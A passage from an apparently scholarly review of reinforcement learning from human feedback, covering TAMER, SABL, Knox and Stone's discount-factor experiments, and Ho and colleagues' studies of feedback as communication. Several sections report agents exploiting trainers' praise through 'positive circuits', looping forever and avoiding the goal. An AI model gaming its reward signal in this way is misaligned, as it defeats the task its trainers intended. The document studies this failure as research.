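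In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. Agents that learned from the volunteers' feedback averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 for agents that learned from a simulated teacher. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked down moves that belonged to other strategies, while the volunteers accepted several. But because the volunteers judged recorded games and the agents learned from their labels afterwards, no volunteer could raise their standards as an agent improved. The experiment therefore could not reveal the kind of feedback that causes trouble for TAMER.

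The volunteers were silent after 30% of the actions. Policy Shaping ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better when silence counted as "good". This was partly because the recorded play was better than random. Even labelling every recorded action "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad".

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, instead make the meaning of silence depend on the trainer. Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing after mistakes, so their silence means "wrong". The silence of a trainer who only punishes means "right". Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she thinks correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after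 one she thinks wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong

A trainer who mainly rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She would be silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent has four possible actions and no information about which is correct, each starts with a 25% probability of being correct. After one silence, the probability for the action it tried falls to about 5%. An explicit reward would have raised it to about 86%.

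A second version, I-SABL, estimates μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions there. In online studies where people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats, Loftin and colleagues found that their algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a number.

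Trainers differ in how they use reward and punishment, but the proportions depend heavily on who they are. In 227 sessions with volunteers, some from dog-training groups, 125 trainers mainly rewarded, 93 usually both rewarded and punished, and only six mainly punished. In three studies with paid online workers, about 86% of sessions fell into the group that used both.

SABL and Policy Shaping avoid one of TAMER's problems because they do not rate an action lower when praise for it weakens. But both look for a fixed target policy. In the three-action example, the trainer sincerely praises a beginner's middle action because it is an improvement, and both algorithms would have to treat that praise as the trainer's mistake.

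### Why trainers fall silent

SABL also assumes that a trainer's habits of withholding feedback stay the same throughout a session, but they changed in the first Tetris study. Feedback per game rose until the third game, as the games grew longer, and then dropped sharply although the games stayed about as long. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game. They told Knox and Stone that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

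The agents were still far from optimal, so a trainer who reported optimal advantage would still have had plenty to criticise. The trainers' silence fits better with the idea that they compared each action with the agent's current policy, as it did with Cobot, because an action that the agent already takes every time has no advantage over that policy. But the trainers may have given up or grown tired. The emailed instructions for the artificial intelligence researchers also said they could stop giving feedback if the agent was so good that they got bored.

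If fatigue were the whole explanation, feedback would decline however the agent behaved. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that bears on this, although it was designed to test whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. Seventy-nine students trained Tetris agents. One group trained ordinary TAMER agents, while another trained agents that chose worse moves when their trainer's recent feedback became less frequent. Agents in a third group also made bad moves, but timed them by the feedback of a trainer in the second group. This separated the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to a drop in the trainer's own feedback.

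Across all the students analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. But many agents had never learned to play. Near the end of training, 23 of the 79 cleared at most one line per game. Deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that plays badly, so Knox and colleagues looked separately at trainers whose agents had become competent. Among these, the ten whose agents reacted to silence gave feedback more often than the 16 with ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The difference suggests that successful trainers still had energy to respond when the agent got worse, but the groups were small and Knox and colleagues selected them after seeing the results.

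In their other experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether people give less feedback because they know they are teaching. They expected that teachers might stop once the agent seemed good enough. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording, although the agent learned in both cases. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced equally good agents, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. This supports treating feedback as commentary, as TAMER does, since people who thought they were only commenting trained the agent just as well. It does not show that people's standards stayed fixed, because both groups watched an agent that was improving.

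## Trainers' positive bias and agents that avoid the goal

Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative feedback from each of 46 trainers and found that 45 gave more positive than negative feedback. These included all 27 students who knew they were teaching a Tetris agent, although some of the agents barely learned to play. The other 19 people trained the mountain car. Eighteen of them gave more positive feedback, and one gave equal amounts.

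A good agent deserves praise, so these totals show a bias only if trainers gave more praise than the agent had earned. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests measuring such biases by comparing people's feedback with a reference set of known labels. Knox and Stone had no such labels, but the worst Tetris agents are a reasonable substitute. Eight of them could not clear ten lines a game, and many of the eight averaged less than one. Their trainers still gave more praise than criticism. (*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) puts the share of such trainers at 17%, which is eight out of all 46. Among the Tetris trainers alone it is 30%.)

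Players in Sophie's Kitchen, who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, also favored positive rewards. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. In the first quarter of training, when Sophie was usually at its worst, 16 of the 18 players already gave more positive rewards than negative ones. This is evidence against Thomaz and colleagues' initial assumption that the bias arose because Sophie improved and earned more praise.

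In interviews, several players said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treated the robot as a social partner who needed encouragement, and may have felt bad about punishing it. They also suggest that players gave up on negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them, but this explanation fits the Tetris and mountain car results less well. A TAMER agent lowers its prediction for an action as soon as the trainer punishes it, and often switches to another action the next time. Its trainers still favored positive feedback, even though they could see that punishment worked.

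The idea that trainers compare each action with what the learner usually does doesn't explain the bias either. Advantage is measured against the policy's own average, so the advantages of the actions an agent takes average to zero, however well or badly it behaves. In the earlier example with three actions, the beginner's rare good choices have advantages of about +1 and +2, while its usual choice has an advantage of −0.03. A trainer who left out such faint criticism would look positively biased, but she would praise only about one action in 50, and players in Sophie's Kitchen praised far more often than that. She would also become more critical as the agent improved, because an expert's rare mistakes have large negative advantages. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* describes the opposite pattern in earlier tests of TAMER, where trainers became more positive as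 the robot got better. At least some of the praise must therefore have another source, plausibly encouragement.

### A loop that is worth more than the goal

Extra praise does no harm to an agent that considers only the next piece of feedback. If a trainer adds 1 to all her feedback, the same action still has the highest predicted feedback. Extra praise does matter to an agent that adds up future feedback, because the agent collects more praise the longer it keeps going.

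Knox and Stone use the term "behavioural circuit" for a sequence of actions that ends where it began, so that the agent can repeat it forever, as when a robot walks in a circle. A circuit is positive if the feedback from one lap adds up to more than zero. Positive circuits are a problem in episodic tasks, where the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise.

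Suppose a robot is at a junction. One direction takes it round a four-step loop back to the junction, and the trainer gives the four steps +1, +1, 0 and −1. The other direction takes it to the goal in ten steps, and she gives +1 for each step and 5 more when the robot arrives. She clearly prefers the path to the goal, which averages 1.5 per step, compared with 0.25 for the loop.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the two choices are worth

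loop forever = (1 + γ − γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

path to the goal = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) + 5γ⁹

| Discount factor γ | Loop forever | Path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 25.9 | 14.1 |
| 1 | No limit | 15 |

The robot does better by going to the goal at γ = 0.75, the value used in Sophie's Kitchen, but better by circling at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, an endless loop is worth roughly its average feedback per step divided by 1 − γ, so even slightly positive average feedback adds up to a large total. To make going to the goal better at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give almost 18 extra on arrival instead of 5, and at γ = 1 no arrival reward would be large enough.

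The robot avoids the goal because her feedback is too positive overall. If she gave 1 less on every step, the loop would earn 0, 0, −1 and −2, and the path would earn nothing until the final +5. The robot would then go to the goal at any γ above 0, even though she would still rate each step the same relative to the others.

Programmers who wrote extra rewards by hand had run into this kind of loop by 1998. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier conference paper, Knox and Stone connected it with human feedback, a link they believed was new. The same loops later appeared in reward models fitted to pairwise preferences.

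### The mountain car with stored feedback

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on feedback they already had. For each of the 19 mountain car trainers, they fitted a model Ĥ of that person's feedback, froze it, and used it as the reward function for a version of Sarsa that could search up to three steps ahead. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Every agent practised for 4,000 episodes, each of which ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

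At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top in the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them produced this result. The same models had led to good driving at low discount factors.

The agents were doing well by their own learning objective. With every model, the agent collected more predicted feedback per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Agents at γ = 1 typically drove well at first, for a period that varied by model, then quickly got worse as they continued to learn. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

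However, the trainers had never seen these agents. They had taught TAMER agents, which have γ = 0, and Knox and Stone strongly suspected that people adjust their feedback to the algorithm they are training. A trainer who saw the car driving in circles might stop praising it.

### Live trainers at five discount factors

To allow for this, Knox and Stone needed an agent that people could train live at any discount factor. They built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback with value iteration, a standard method for working out the long-term value of every state. While one part of the program updates Ĥ from the trainer's key presses, another repeatedly applies

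V(s) ← max over actions a of [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

to every state in turn. Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, which the program knows in advance. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term disappears, and VI-TAMER chooses actions exactly as TAMER does.

The task was a maze of 30 squares in which a robot frog had to find water. The shortest route took 19 moves. The frog moved about every 0.8 seconds, and VI-TAMER went through all the squares about 40 times between moves. Its behaviour was therefore close to the best possible for the feedback it had received so far. If it did badly at the task, Knox and Stone could blame the learning objective rather than a slow algorithm.

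Knox and Stone recruited people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. One key gave a reward of +1 and another gave −1, and pressing a key repeatedly made the signal stronger. They told people to teach the frog to find the water as fast as possible, but let them decide how to use the keys. Trainers whose frogs performed in the top half earned a 25% bonus. After some practice, the real session lasted until the frog reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone excluded incomplete records and people who gave almost no feedback, which left 42 trainers.

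Success fell steadily as γ rose. Trainers at γ = 0 were significantly more likely to get the frog to the water all five times than trainers at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. With only seven to ten people in each group, the experiment can't show exactly at what γ success starts to fall, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

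Because the maze is small, Knox and Stone could also search each trainer's finished feedback model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (Elsewhere they give this share as 66.7% and 86.6%, neither of which matches the count.) Even among trainers who gave mostly negative feedback, half created at least one positive circuit. The seven trainers who created none all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism.

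### Trainers who became more negative

At γ = 0, all trainers gave mainly positive feedback, as in the earlier TAMER experiments. At γ = 0.7, five of eight did, roughly in line with Sophie's Kitchen. But at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most trainers gave more negative feedback than positive. Across all five groups, 66.7% of trainers were mainly positive, a much weaker positive bias than in the older data.

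Trainers were assigned to frogs at random, so the groups should have started out with similar habits. Knox and Stone offer two explanations for the difference between them. The first is that, at high discount factors, trainers who praised too much may have failed because their frogs never reached the water. That can explain why the successful trainers at high γ were negative, but not why feedback also became more negative as γ rose across all the trainers, including the unsuccessful ones. The second is that people changed their feedback in response to what the frog did. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked".

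This could have been a deliberate strategy or honest criticism of a frog that kept wandering off. Either way, the positive bias depends partly on how the learner behaves, so a designer who measures it with one algorithm can't assume it will be the same with another. The Tetris trainers kept praising agents that played very badly, but those agents reacted to each key press in a way the trainers could follow.

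The adjustment was usually too small. In every group, no trainer's frog reached the water if the ratio of praise to criticism was above a certain limit, and this limit fell as γ rose. A trainer at γ = 0.99 who noticed that praise wasn't working and cut it by half could still be above the limit. It is also strange to have to teach the frog to find the water by punishing it for most of the journey, including for steps in the right direction.

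### Negative feedback and other ways to end an episode

The designer could make all feedback negative, for example by treating one key as −1 and the other as 0. Every extra step would then lower the agent's total reward, so the agent would try to finish quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every possible ending is a good one. A car that loses a point every second can stop its losses fastest by crashing. The designer would have to know beforehand which endings the trainer wanted, and the trainer could no longer decide that for herself.

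Both problems have also occurred in agents trained from demonstrations, without any human praise. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles an expert's, and the agent treats the score as a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares scores that are always positive, always negative or mixed. With positive rewards, agents in every task kept going until the time limit and never learned what to do. Negative rewards worked when success was the only way to finish. In tasks that could also end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than mixed rewards.

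In both cases, the cause is that the learner treats the end of an episode as worth zero. Ending early is therefore worse than continuing if all rewards before the end are positive, and better if they are all negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a version of this problem with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and finish early. Every reward is +1 in one variant and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to prolong episodes regardless of the reward will do well on the first variant and badly on the second.

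Knox and Stone also consider giving the goal a lasting positive value, as if the agent kept earning reward after reaching it. They think this may be closer to how animals live, since finishing one activity usually frees an animal to gain something from the next. However, the designer would have to choose that value, while their preferred solution sets it automatically.

### Sending the agent back to the start

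Knox and Stone made the task continuing, meaning that it never ends from the agent's point of view. When the frog reaches the water, the program puts it back at the start and treats this as an ordinary move, so feedback on the next journey counts towards the value of finishing the current one.

In the junction example, suppose that reaching the goal returns the robot to the junction. Repeatedly taking the path is then worth about 148 at γ = 0.99, while the loop is still worth 25.9. The path now has the higher value because it earns more per step, as the trainer's feedback already indicated. Constant encouragement also no longer affects the ranking of policies, because an extra 1 on every step adds 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at this discount factor, to the value of each one.

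Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change and 107 trainers, as they first reported in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). Success no longer fell between γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. The group at 0.99 had the highest share of frogs that reached the water all five times, though the differences among the four groups below γ = 1 were not significant. Performance was somewhat lower at γ = 1, as one would expect, because any policy with positive average feedback earns unlimited total feedback over an endless task.

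The relation between praise and performance also changed. In the episodic maze, frogs that got more praise did worse. In the continuing maze, the better frogs received a larger share of praise at discount factors up to 0.9, as one would expect without knowing about positive circuits.

These trainers took part at a different time from the earlier ones, so trainers were not randomly assigned to the two mazes. But the group at γ = 0 provides a check, because the two versions of the task are identical at that discount factor. Success at γ = 0 was lower in the second experiment, though not significantly. Better trainers therefore don't seem to explain the improvement at high discount factors.

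Knox and Stone then looked for a benefit that would justify the extra difficulty of a far-sighted agent. They gave the frogs that had reached the water five times two tests without further training. In the first, they started each frog from ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 successful frogs at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten, and frogs with lower discount factors did so less reliably. In the second, they blocked the best route just before the water. Nine of the 19 frogs at γ = 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

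A short-sighted frog learns only which way to turn on each square it was taught about, which is useless when the route changes. A far-sighted frog can also learn that the water is worth reaching, and might even find a better route than its trainer had in mind. The test that starts frogs on unfamiliar squares is the weaker of the two tests, because frogs with different discount factors may have visited those squares more or less often during training.

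*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) also removed early episode endings, but for an unrelated reason. If an episode stops when a simulated robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task from the ending itself. The researchers wanted human judgments to be the only guidance, so they replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about.

### Agents that cannot check every square

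VI-TAMER can update every square dozens of times between moves because the maze has only 30 squares. In a large task, an agent has to focus its updates on the states it could reach soon. Knox and Stone built a second algorithm, aVI-TAMER, to test whether the remedy would still work under this restriction. Before each move, it simulates many possible paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them. States close to the agent get most of the updates.

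In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, frogs with VI-TAMER took an average of 93 moves to first reach the water. Frogs with aVI-TAMER took 272 and were far less likely to reach it ten times before the session ended at 450 moves.

Knox and Stone suspect that positive bias is again responsible. All values start at zero. When the trainer praises the frog's first few moves, the values of nearby squares rise above zero, while distant squares that have not yet been updated stay at zero. The frog therefore keeps returning to the familiar squares. Because it never gets near the water, the trainer can't praise it there, and without that praise it won't go there. Maps of the learned values support this account, since many distant squares were still at zero.

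Starting with high values everywhere would make unexplored squares look attractive, but the frog would then spend a long time trying everything, including moves its trainer had just punished, and would seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone think a milder version, which sets the starting values to an estimate of the average feedback, might work, but they did not test it.

With aVI-TAMER, making the task continuing had no clear effect on overall success, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the 11 frogs in the continuing maze that completed an early journey by the shortest route, four later went back to a longer one, compared with seven of nine in the episodic maze. The numbers are small, and the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

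Results were similar with the stored mountain car models. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance at γ = 0.99 was still much worse than at low discount factors. It was best at γ = 0.7, where the agent took about eight fewer steps than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

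### A pit on the way to the water

In all these experiments, the agent could finish only by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone therefore added a pit closer to the start than the water was, and told trainers to keep the frog out of the pit. Trainers used either VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER at γ = 0.99, in either an episodic or a continuing version of the maze. After exclusions, each of the four groups had 14 to 16 people.

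The pit closed a loophole in the episodic maze. Previously, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the water was the only escape from punishment. With a pit nearby, a frog that is only ever punished does best to jump into the pit as soon as possible.

VI-TAMER did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one, where both the pit and the positive circuits were obstacles (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). Praise also made up a larger share of trainers' feedback in the continuing version, whichever algorithm they used. For aVI-TAMER the two versions again gave similar results, contrary to Knox and Stone's prediction that the pit would widen the gap between them.

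In the episodic maze, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER, even though it is worse at maximising feedback. Knox and Stone think this is because it was less likely to find the positive circuits. An agent may end up at the water if it fails to discover that circling forever is the most rewarding behaviour. A designer who improves the algorithm without changing the objective could therefore make the agent worse at its task.

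Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors for practical systems, since most real tasks are too large for an agent to keep every state up to date. They considered far-sighted agents in continuing tasks more promising for research, because only those agents had learned anything about where the trainer wanted them to go.

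## Experiments on reward and punishment as communication

Knox and Stone treated positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn a net reward, as a fault to design around. Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil realised that the same loops could be used to infer what a teacher expects of her learner. A teacher has a reason to keep these loops out of her feedback if she thinks the learner is trying to collect rewards, but not if she thinks the learner will interpret each reward as a message.

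*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments based on this idea. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed both and added five more.

### Two learners in one garden

Suppose Fido's owner wants him to walk to the house along a path and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for a step in the right direction. She may expect him to repeat the step to get another biscuit, which Ho and colleagues call reinforcement. Or she may expect him to conclude from the biscuit that the step was correct, which they call communication.

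Their task is a three-by-three grid. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The table shows how two teachers might respond if the dog instead leaves the path just before the house and walks back to the start through the garden. The teachers are modelled on two simulated teachers in the 2019 paper, with 0.5 for a moderate signal and 1 for a strong one.

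| Step | Teacher who sends messages | Teacher who sets incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Up from the start | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up to the corner | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right along the top | +0.5 | 0 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down again, still in the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total for the lap | +1 | −1 |

Both teachers give 1 for entering the house. If the dog has ten steps, the first teacher's feedback totals 2.5 for a dog that goes straight home and 3.5 for one that walks a lap first. With no time limit, a dog that cares enough about future rewards would never go home. The second teacher's dog only loses reward by walking the lap. An incentive teacher could also praise the early steps, as long as she punished the other steps in the loop enough to cancel the gain. The two hypotheses therefore differ over whether the whole loop gives a net positive reward,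 not over the feedback for any single step.

A learner that reads messages is safe with either teacher's loop because it does not collect anything. Ho and colleagues call it an action-feedback learner in 2015 and an action-signalling learner in 2019. Like Policy Shaping and SABL, it asks which policy the teacher has in mind. In the 2019 version, feedback f runs from −1 to +1, and the learner assumes that its likelihood is

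1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct

1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong

Suppose three actions are possible on a tile and the learner starts with equal probabilities for which is correct. Praise of 0.5 for going up raises the probability that "up" is correct from 33% to 58%, and a second 0.5 raises it to 79%. Feedback of zero leaves the probability unchanged.

### Feedback on single steps

The first experiment had 39 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched 24 dogs take a single step, which covered every possible move on the grid, and responded with a slider. The slider's marked points were a mild electric shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and a few treats. According to the instructions, punishments and rewards at equal distances from the middle were equally strong.

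The six steps of the lap earned +1.20 on average, and Ho and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that made the lap profitable. Only one person's feedback resembled that of an incentive teacher. In 2019, Ho and colleagues also checked whether people would have recognised that the loops were profitable. They asked each person which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback, and counted a loop through the garden only if that person's answers implied that the dog would prefer it to no feedback. Thirty-six people still created at least one loop, counting two-step loops on the path where both steps earned a reward.

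The communication hypothesis describes some of these teachers better than others. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Those teachers created the easiest loops, since a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. But their feedback was also a poor guide to which action was right. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told people to teach the dog both to stay on the path and to go into the house.

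The slider mixed shocks and biscuits, which look like reinforcement, with scolding and praise, which look like communication. A second experiment separated the two kinds. Forty people used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another 40 used a scale with two strengths each of scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created loops. People evidently used biscuits and praise in much the same way.

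These results have another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their two learners behave identically if the reward-maximiser has a discount factor near zero. A teacher who thinks that dogs respond only to the latest biscuit would reward every correct step and so create the same loops, even if she meant the biscuits as plain reinforcement. Participants' answers about dogs' preferences are partial evidence against this explanation, since 35 of the 39 people said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, which implies a discount factor above 0.79. But someone can believe that a dog would be happy with the whole sequence without believing that it would plan six steps ahead to get it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people do not set incentives for a far-sighted learner, but weaker evidence that they are not reinforcing a short-sighted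 one.

### Learners that exploited the praise

In the last three experiments, the learner responded to each teacher's feedback. Each experiment had 180 people, divided among six learning programs. Two programs read feedback as messages, and four maximised reward. Two of those four were model-free, meaning they learned the value of each action by trial and error. The other two were model-based, meaning they had a map of the grid and could plan. One model-free and one model-based program started optimistic about steps they had not tried.

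People taught their learner for ten "game days" of up to ten steps each. In the first two experiments, the learners were dogs, which took a random step 20% of the time in the first experiment and never in the second. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without tracking mud onto a white carpet. His teachers could praise or scold him.

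Ho and colleagues first ran simulations to check that the task was possible. A simulated teacher that set incentives eventually taught all six programs, including those that read messages. That teacher rewarded only the final step and punished steps backward or into the garden. A teacher that sent messages succeeded mainly with the programs that read them. Incentives would therefore have been safer for a teacher who did not know what kind of learner she had.

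The human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path. However, only the programs that read messages reliably went on to the goal, while the reward-maximisers tended to stay behind and collect praise. The better a program was at maximising reward, the less success people generally had in teaching it. (Knox and Stone had found something similar in their maze with a pit, where the weaker algorithm did better in the episodic version.)

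Teachers kept rewarding the steps that their learners were exploiting. Ho and colleagues compared the feedback for the three correct steps before the last one. Rewards for these steps declined a little over the ten days, but no faster for reward-maximisers. In the first experiment, the model-based dogs, which were best at exploiting praise, received slightly more of it than the model-free dogs. In the second, people gave reward-maximisers slightly more for the correct steps nearest the house. In the third, feedback did not differ detectably between the programs.

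This seems to conflict with the maze experiment in which Knox and Stone's trainers became more critical as the discount factor rose. But Knox and Stone measured the balance of all feedback, whereas Ho and colleagues looked only at rewards for correct steps. A learner that keeps turning back gives its teacher more wrong steps to punish, so the total can become more negative even if the teacher judges each step as before. Some of Ho and colleagues' teachers may also have punished backward steps more harshly, though not enough to keep the loops from earning net positive reward.

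This persistence is the paper's best evidence that people do not think in terms of incentives, since the incentives were visibly failing. It is weaker evidence of what the teachers believed instead. They saw at most 100 steps, and in two of the experiments a fifth of those were random, so some teachers may not have realized that their own praise was causing the failure.

### From cartoon dogs to real ones

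All seven experiments used the same map of nine tiles and online workers, who knew that the dogs and the boy were not real. The teachers gave up nothing by handing out treats, and the learners had no wishes of their own. A real dog might be tired or hungry, or want to get indoors, and any of these could make a small loop not worth walking. If so, dog owners may often create loops without ever seeing a dog exploit one, and would have no reason to learn to avoid them.

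This weakens one conclusion in Ho's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, which gives more detail on the early experiments. In the first, a third of the participants owned a dog and a third had children, but the loops that each group created were no less profitable than those of the other participants. Ho concludes that the tendency is innate, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and people can only learn from experience to correct a mistake if it has consequences.

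The experiment with Alex shows that the pattern extends beyond dogs, at least on a screen. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

### Why a learner should infer the teacher's intention

If people use feedback to communicate, a learner will do better to interpret it as communication. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Social is special* that a learner who knows it is being taught should look for the teacher's intention, even when it could collect rewards.

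The argument starts from the difference between reward and value. Honey is a reward to a forager, while a path that leads to honey has value. A forager on her own can find the path only by trial and error, but a teacher may already know it. A learner who treats the teacher's smile as a reward learns where to get smiles, whereas one who treats it as information about value can learn what the teacher knows.

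Teaching through praise can have a lasting effect if the learner treats the praise as information. Ho and colleagues imagine a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If his praise is only a reward, she should gradually stop sharing once he leaves the room and the praise ends. But if she learned from it that sharing is worthwhile, his leaving gives her no reason to change her mind. The belief would eventually fade if sharing never led to anything she wanted, but by then she may have made friends. As partial evidence that taught behaviour can last, Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than other children did. They may just have come to like the taste, so this does not show that they had treated the rewards as information.

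A learner who treats feedback as a message can also learn about actions nobody has commented on. For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach a knife on the kitchen counter. If he thinks about why she objected, he can work out that the knife is the problem and leave it alone even if he finds another way up. He has no particular reason to make that connection if he only registers an unpleasant experience with a chair.

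Ho and colleagues add that a learner can infer something about the alternatives from a reward for one action. If a teacher rewards only the best of several actions, the learner can infer that the others are no better. This works only if the teacher considers the alternatives when she chooses her feedback. They mention several ways she might do so, such as rewarding an action according to how likely she would be to choose it herself. None of these rules requires her to consider how often the learner chooses each alternative, which she would have to do if she based her feedback on advantage.

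The argument holds only if the learner can recognise when someone is trying to teach it and can reason about another mind. Ho and colleagues draw most of their evidence from studies of how children imitate, and admit that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and punishment. The teacher must also know something useful and be willing to share it. A learner who adopts the values of a selfish or mistaken teacher could be worse off than one who only pursues the rewards.

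### Rewards that shrink as the learner improves

The action-signalling learner's formulas don't include its current policy. The success of such learners therefore supports the claim that feedback is a message, but not the stronger claim that the message depends on what the learner usually does. The two remaining experiments come closer to testing the stronger claim because they show how people reward the same correct step as a learner improves.

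In these experiments, the dog followed a script, although the participants believed they were training it. The first experiment had 37 participants and lasted eight game days. The dog moved at random for two days, improved over the next three and performed perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the profitable lap, which was now worth 0.67 on average, compared with 1.20 when people judged isolated steps. Of the 37 participants, 24 still made the lap profitable. Rewards for correct steps had declined as the dog improved. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully explain this decline, and suggest that teachers may take the learner's history into account.

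The second experiment, with 41 participants, tested whether the rewards would eventually disappear. The dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the lap on day 12. The net reward for the lap averaged only 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, though it was still positive for 21 participants. Correct steps before the last one still earned an average of 0.43, only slightly less than ordinary praise. Ho found a significant decline in rewards for just 17 participants, and only three stopped rewarding completely.

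A teacher who reported only advantage, meaning how much better an action was than the dog's usual behaviour, would have given nothing by then. The teachers knew how well the dog was doing. While it was improving, their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability. At most, their rewards reflected a comparison with the dog's usual behaviour plus a good deal of steady encouragement.

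Even the decline has other possible explanations. People may have grown bored, or they may have been deliberately weaning the dog off treats. Ho's thesis offers some support for weaning, since the 16 people with some dog-training experience reduced their rewards more consistently than the other 25. Weaning depends on the learner's progress, but a teacher can do it without thinking that the step has become any less good.

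The experiments with responsive learners give mixed evidence on whether people praise a step less once the learner takes it reliably. Rewards for correct steps fell by about 0.01 per day in the two experiments where learners kept making random moves, by about 0.03 in the one where learners did not, and by 0.03 to 0.05 with the scripted dogs. These differences are consistent with people praising reliable steps less, although different people took part in each experiment. But within each experiment with responsive learners, the rate of decline did not differ significantly between programs that mastered the task and programs that never did.

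A better test would compare dogs that improve with dogs that get worse, since boredom should reduce praise for both. In the longer scripted experiment, the dog got worse on day 13, but Ho and colleagues analysed rewards only up to day 12. MacGlashan and colleagues made the comparison directly and based a learning algorithm on the result.

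## How COACH handles feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour

Like Ho and colleagues, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog, but they compared how people rated the same step by dogs with different training histories. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them by a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

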